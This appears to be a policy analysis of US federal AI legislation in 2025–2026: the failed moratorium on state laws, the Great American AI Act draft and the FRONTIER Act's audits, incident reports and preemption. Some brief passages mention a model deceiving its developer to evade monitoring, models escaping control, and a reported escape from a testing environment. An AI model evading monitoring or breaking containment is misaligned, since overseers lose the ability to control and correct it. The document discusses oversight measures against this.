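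Obernolte was right on this narrow point, since a company that used a chatbot to defraud its customers would still have broken state law. But states pass AI laws mostly where they think general laws fall short. For example, a law against deception may not require a company to tell patients that software helped deny their claim, and the moratorium would have suspended an AI law that did.

Kak pointed out that general laws also tend to take effect after the damage is done. She cited a 14-year-old boy in Orlando who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and said that no remedy could undo such a harm. If existing rules were enough, she argued, companies would not be releasing so many similar products. Obernolte answered that Congress would soon write the missing rules, so his case depended on Congress acting quickly.

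By early December 2026, seventeen months after the moratorium would have taken effect, Congress had passed no general law on AI. California, New York and Illinois had meanwhile enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The moratorium would have kept California from enforcing its law, which took effect in January 2026. Obernolte could argue that a moratorium would have forced Congress to move faster, and nobody can rule that out. He could also argue that events had confirmed his warning about a patchwork of state laws. State regulation of AI was still expanding in 2026, with interest from both parties, according to Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026), published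 by a technology trade association.

### How far it departed from the Task Force

At the 21 May hearing, Schrier also read a statement from Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, who compared the moratorium with the Task Force's report. Pallone noted that the Task Force had recommended a study of existing laws and had advised Congress to be precise about the definitions and scope of any preemption. The moratorium came before any study and covered almost every kind of automated decision.

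The comparison is fair. The Task Force had also listed experimentation as an advantage of state regulation because it shows Congress which policies work, and a ten-year halt would have ended most of those experiments. Obernolte told the hearing that it hurt his heart to see the issue become partisan after 24 members of both parties had worked on it together. But those members had agreed only to study preemption, and the moratorium would have settled the question in a bill that Republicans wrote to pass without Democratic votes. The moratorium also differed greatly from the "issue by issue" approach he had recommended in February.

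### Defeat in the Senate

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to connect it more closely to the budget. Under his version, states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, allowed it to proceed. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses.

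Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, she said the new wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's online safety and privacy. Democrats also argued that federal laws should come first. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

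The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing it. Still, the moratorium's supporters could not find a version that would unite even the Republicans. Trump signed the budget bill without it on 4 July.

### The November attempt and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said they were looking for a way to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defence bill. Trump backed the idea on social media and called for "one Federal Standard". Quinlan reported that critics saw no connection between the ban and defence. On 26 November the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter in which members of Congress opposed both the attempt and a planned executive order on the same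 subject. Republican leaders dropped the proposal in early December.

Trump signed the order on 11 December. A president cannot cancel state laws, so he relied on the Justice Department's lawsuits and the threat to broadband money that Lofgren later criticised. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and White House advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws. The bill was to leave alone the three areas that Kratsios later listed for Obernolte's subcommittee. These exceptions applied only to the advisers' proposal, not to the lawsuits.

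Obernolte welcomed the exceptions in February 2026 and hoped they would reassure people that there would be "state lanes for regulation". The exceptions and his earlier remarks suggest he would leave the states general consumer protection, child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own use of AI. The White House's later proposals to Congress were similar. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, they would also preserve state control over zoning, but states could not regulate the development of AI or penalise developers when other people used their models to break the law.

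He had also changed his mind about the method. He said he hoped to avoid another moratorium and wanted Congress to put federal rules and preemption "in the same piece of legislation". This was close to what he had said a year earlier about preempting something with nothing. He also had a practical reason. He told the same conference that such a law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore votes from some Democrats.

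### The request to the Government Accountability Office

On 18 February 2026, Babin and Obernolte asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for Congress, to review the federal and state laws that govern AI. In the letter, published by the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026), they quoted the Task Force's recommendation for such a study. They wanted GAO to cover both laws written for AI and older laws that could apply to it.

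The request carried out one of the Task Force's main recommendations on preemption, fourteen months after the report and nine months after the moratorium. Babin and Obernolte set no deadline, and they did not ask GAO which state laws Congress should displace or how much the differences between states' laws cost small firms. Even a thorough reply might therefore leave Obernolte's main economic argument untested.

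GAO does not appear to have published the review by early December 2026. In September 2025, before the request, it listed 94 federal requirements on AI in government, but the list did not cover state law. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on 20 November 2026, is about a different subject. Obernolte did not wait for the review before releasing a draft bill with Trahan in June 2026. The draft combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

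## The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

In January 2026 Obernolte told his subcommittee to expect a bill called the Great American AI Act. On 4 June he and Trahan released it as a 269-page discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing it. The draft combined federal rules and preemption in one bill, as Obernolte had said in February he wanted. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California, joined them in releasing it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an op-ed in which Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

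For three years, states would be unable to regulate the development of AI models, which would give Republicans part of what they had sought with the moratorium. In return, the largest developers would have federal safety duties, which Democrats had wanted Congress to enact before displacing any state law.

Most of the draft's pages dealt with other subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a permanent NAIRR, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a large research programme on AI and jobs. Employers would also have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

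### The bargain in the June draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their general laws, and people could still sue under the common law. States could also regulate anything that happens after a developer releases a model, including how businesses use it.

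California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed it among the laws the draft would preempt. Another California law, SB 1120, stops health insurers from letting software alone decide that a patient does not need treatment. That law would stand because it governs how insurers use AI and imposes no requirements on the company that trained the model.

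The line is less clear than these examples suggest. AB 2013 requires a developer to publish its summary when it makes a system available to the public. California could therefore argue that the law regulates release, which the draft leaves to the states, and the courts might have had to decide whether it does.

Trahan's office used a different word, "federalize", for what the draft would do to the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call found no such distinction in the draft. Still, the word describes the bargain fairly well, because the federal duties resembled the state ones and state attorneys general could help enforce them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and violations could cost up to $1 million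 a day.

They would also have to hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. The draft calls these auditors independent verification organisations. CAISI would decide whether applicants were independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods, then review the auditors' twice-yearly reports on developers. It could refer violations to the Justice Department and revoke the licences of auditors that failed in their duties. To pay for this, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers.

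This would have been a big change for a body whose work with companies is voluntary. It also fitted awkwardly with the draft's confidentiality rule, which was the same as the one in Obernolte's separate CAISI bill. A developer might have argued that the rule kept regulators from using its audit papers, which would have made the papers useless for enforcement.

The preemption, the developers' duties and CAISI's legal basis would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would put pressure on Congress more effectively than the ten-year moratorium, since companies would lose their protection from state laws at the same time as the public lost the federal rules. But preemption would begin at once, while developers would have a year to publish their plans and hire auditors. For much of that year, California would be unable to enforce its own requirement for a safety plan,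 with no federal requirement in its place.

### Objections from both directions

House Democrats' commission on AI said it did not support the draft in its current form, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which attributed Democrats' concern mainly to preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. The article's title overstates the draft's reach, because the draft did not affect laws that apply to products already on sale, as most consumer protection laws do.

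Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. His group had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He said state laws on child safety and consumer protection already did far more for Americans.

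Many of the laws Steinhauser had in mind would have survived, since they deal with how people use AI. Carson's objection is stronger. If a new model proved dangerous in a way Congress had not foreseen, no state could have required developers to test for that danger during training, and Congress has been slow to pass anything on AI.

Republicans had the opposite worry. Hooper Lundy reported that some in the House feared the draft would inhibit innovation, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Two days before the draft came out, Trump had signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models only if the developers volunteered. The draft also did much less for industry than the moratorium would have. It would leave in place state rules on software for hiring or insurance,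 and people could still sue developers. It also lacked the protection that the White House had wanted for developers when other people misused their models.

Preemption would have done little even for the "two innovators in a garage" whom Obernolte likes to mention. A start-up of that size usually builds a product on someone else's model, so the state laws that affect it are mostly about how AI is used. Companies that train their own models would have gained the most.

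The sponsors responded to some of these objections. Trahan's office argued that rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers belong at the federal level and would work better there. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin says that fifty sets of state laws would hold back American companies while doing little for consumers, and that the draft would leave states able to protect children. Peters called the draft a first step and conceded that it would not deal with every problem. Obernolte said he wanted criticism to help him strengthen the bill before introducing it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

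### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July, seven weeks later, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It contains the rules for frontier developers and leaves out the sections on jobs, education, cybersecurity, whistleblowers, NAIRR and CAISI.

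The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into tiers by their size over the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over three years | Main duties |
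|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; register with the Commerce Department; hire an outside firm for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

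The June draft had measured size by revenue alone. According to Obernolte's office, Franklin said that adding a spending test would confine the act to a handful of companies and spare start-ups. But because a developer has to meet both tests to leave the lowest tier, a laboratory that had raised and spent billions without selling anything would stay there, however powerful its model.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. If better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the act would not cover that model until Congress amended the law.

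**Catastrophic risk.** The act addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving help, beyond what is publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price would not count as damage.

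A large developer would publish a risk framework explaining the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it tests for them, how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally, and how it protects the model from theft. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a few vague promises would not satisfy the law. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

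The draft copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, while the FRONTIER Act adopts New York's 72 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of a model, loss of control over it and harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer would also have to report a model that deceived the developer to evade monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and made a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

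### Auditors and emergency orders

Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the auditors, but the FRONTIER Act gives that job to the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. CAISI has no role in the act. The change removes the conflict with the confidentiality rule and lets CAISI remain a centre that companies can approach without dealing with their regulator. But the official who judges the auditors' methods might not have CAISI's testing staff, unless the Commerce Department arranged for the two to work together.

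The act separates two kinds of audit that the draft had combined. A yearly audit of large developers would check whether each company had followed its own framework, and the auditor would not need a licence. A licensed auditor would assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about the findings, and would publish a redacted version of the report.

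An auditor would judge a model "good enough" if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If the auditor thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model will contribute to a disaster costing $50 billion, the expected loss is $50 million, and a widely used model could easily be worth more than that to its users. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a risk that many people would find alarming. The act has no method for weighing deaths against economic benefits, so the result would depend heavily on the Under Secretary's rules and the auditor's judgement.

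Developers would choose their own auditors, which gives them a reason to choose lenient ones. The act tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest and funding. An auditor could also lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected. However, people injured in a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct, which is very hard to prove. The act would penalise a developer for refusing an auditor access or failing to respond to a report, but it has no explicit penalty for rejecting the auditor's recommendations. The Under Secretary might be able to add one by regulation.

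If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could order the developer to stop developing, releasing or using the model. The June draft had no equivalent power. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and in an emergency the Secretary could issue it without warning the company. The company could then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of imminent risk. The company could not go to court until the order was final, unless it raised a constitutional claim.

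The same section would also protect developers by barring any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company might therefore prefer the act to the possibility of a sudden presidential order with no deadline or hearing.

Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison. For most other violations the maximum would remain $1 million a day. State attorneys general could sue developers for those violations, but not for breaking an emergency order.

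### Narrower preemption with no end date

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk that govern what developers must disclose, who audits them and which incidents they must report. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the act's targets. AB 2013 would probably survive this time, because the training data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk. The act would also protect state laws on children's safety, government purchasing and the use of AI, provided the laws on use do not regulate how developers build, test or release models.

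This is much closer than the moratorium or the June draft to the "issue by issue" approach Obernolte recommended in February 2025. Each subject that states could no longer regulate has a matching federal rule. But the three-year limit is gone, so the preemption and the federal duties would last until Congress changed them. Carson's worry about a ceiling therefore applies to fewer laws, but for longer.

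The preemption is also broader than the federal duties, since it protects developers of any AI model while the duties cover only developers of models above the computing threshold. A state could not require a company with a smaller model to disclose the model's catastrophic risks, even though the company would have no federal duty to do so. The timing problem from June remains, since preemption would again begin a year before large developers had to publish their frameworks. The act also forbids states to impose "new" obligations but does not make clear whether a law already in force counts as new. The sponsors' summary suggests they think it does.

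### A regulator for the model itself

The FRONTIER Act regulates the tool itself, which Obernolte had long wanted government to leave alone. A very large developer would need an auditor whether its customers were hospitals or game studios. The Under Secretary would in effect be a federal AI regulator with a narrow remit. A large developer would have to register and pay a fee to operate a frontier model. This is lighter than the permits Obernolte opposed in 2023, because the government could not refuse a properly completed filing. The emergency orders depart further from his position that year, when he thought Congress had little authority to order a pause.

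Obernolte's account suggests he sees the act as an addition to sector-specific regulation. In July he said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" to protect Americans from catastrophic risk. The FDA would still judge the pacemaker, while the act would cover dangers that come from a model's own abilities. The act also defines catastrophic risk, which meets his 2023 condition that Congress name the bad outcomes first.

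The act plainly covers only one of the chatbot harms that Obernolte raised with Humpton in 2025, which is help with a biological weapon. It does not cover teenage suicide or racial bias unless they reach the scale of a catastrophe, so those harms would remain with the states, the courts and any federal agency with authority over the particular use.

### The bill after the midterm elections

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce and, for the parts within its jurisdiction, to the Science Committee. Obernolte's own subcommittee therefore had little control over it. The sponsors had a reason to hurry. Houchin said in July that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Subramanyam wanted a September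 committee vote and new wording on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The House left Washington in mid-September instead, and the act does not appear to have had a committee vote by early December. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill, the most likely way to pass the act before the session ended, but the sponsors had not announced an agreement to attach the act to that bill. Like Obernolte's other bills, the act will lapse in January 2027 if it has not become law.

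Democrats won control of the House in the November elections and will choose the committee and subcommittee chairs when the new Congress meets in January, so Obernolte's chairmanship will end after two years. The most senior position he could then hold on the subcommittee is ranking member, the leader of its minority party members. A ranking member can question witnesses and propose amendments but does not set the agenda.

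The act may have better prospects than his chairmanship, because three of its six sponsors are Democrats and Trahan could introduce it again from the majority side. It would have to compete with many other AI bills that incoming Democrats were preparing within days of the election, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*. Democrats may be less willing to accept preemption now that they control the House, but any bill will still need the signature of Trump, who has asked for a single federal standard. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) suggests that the election could bring such a standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.
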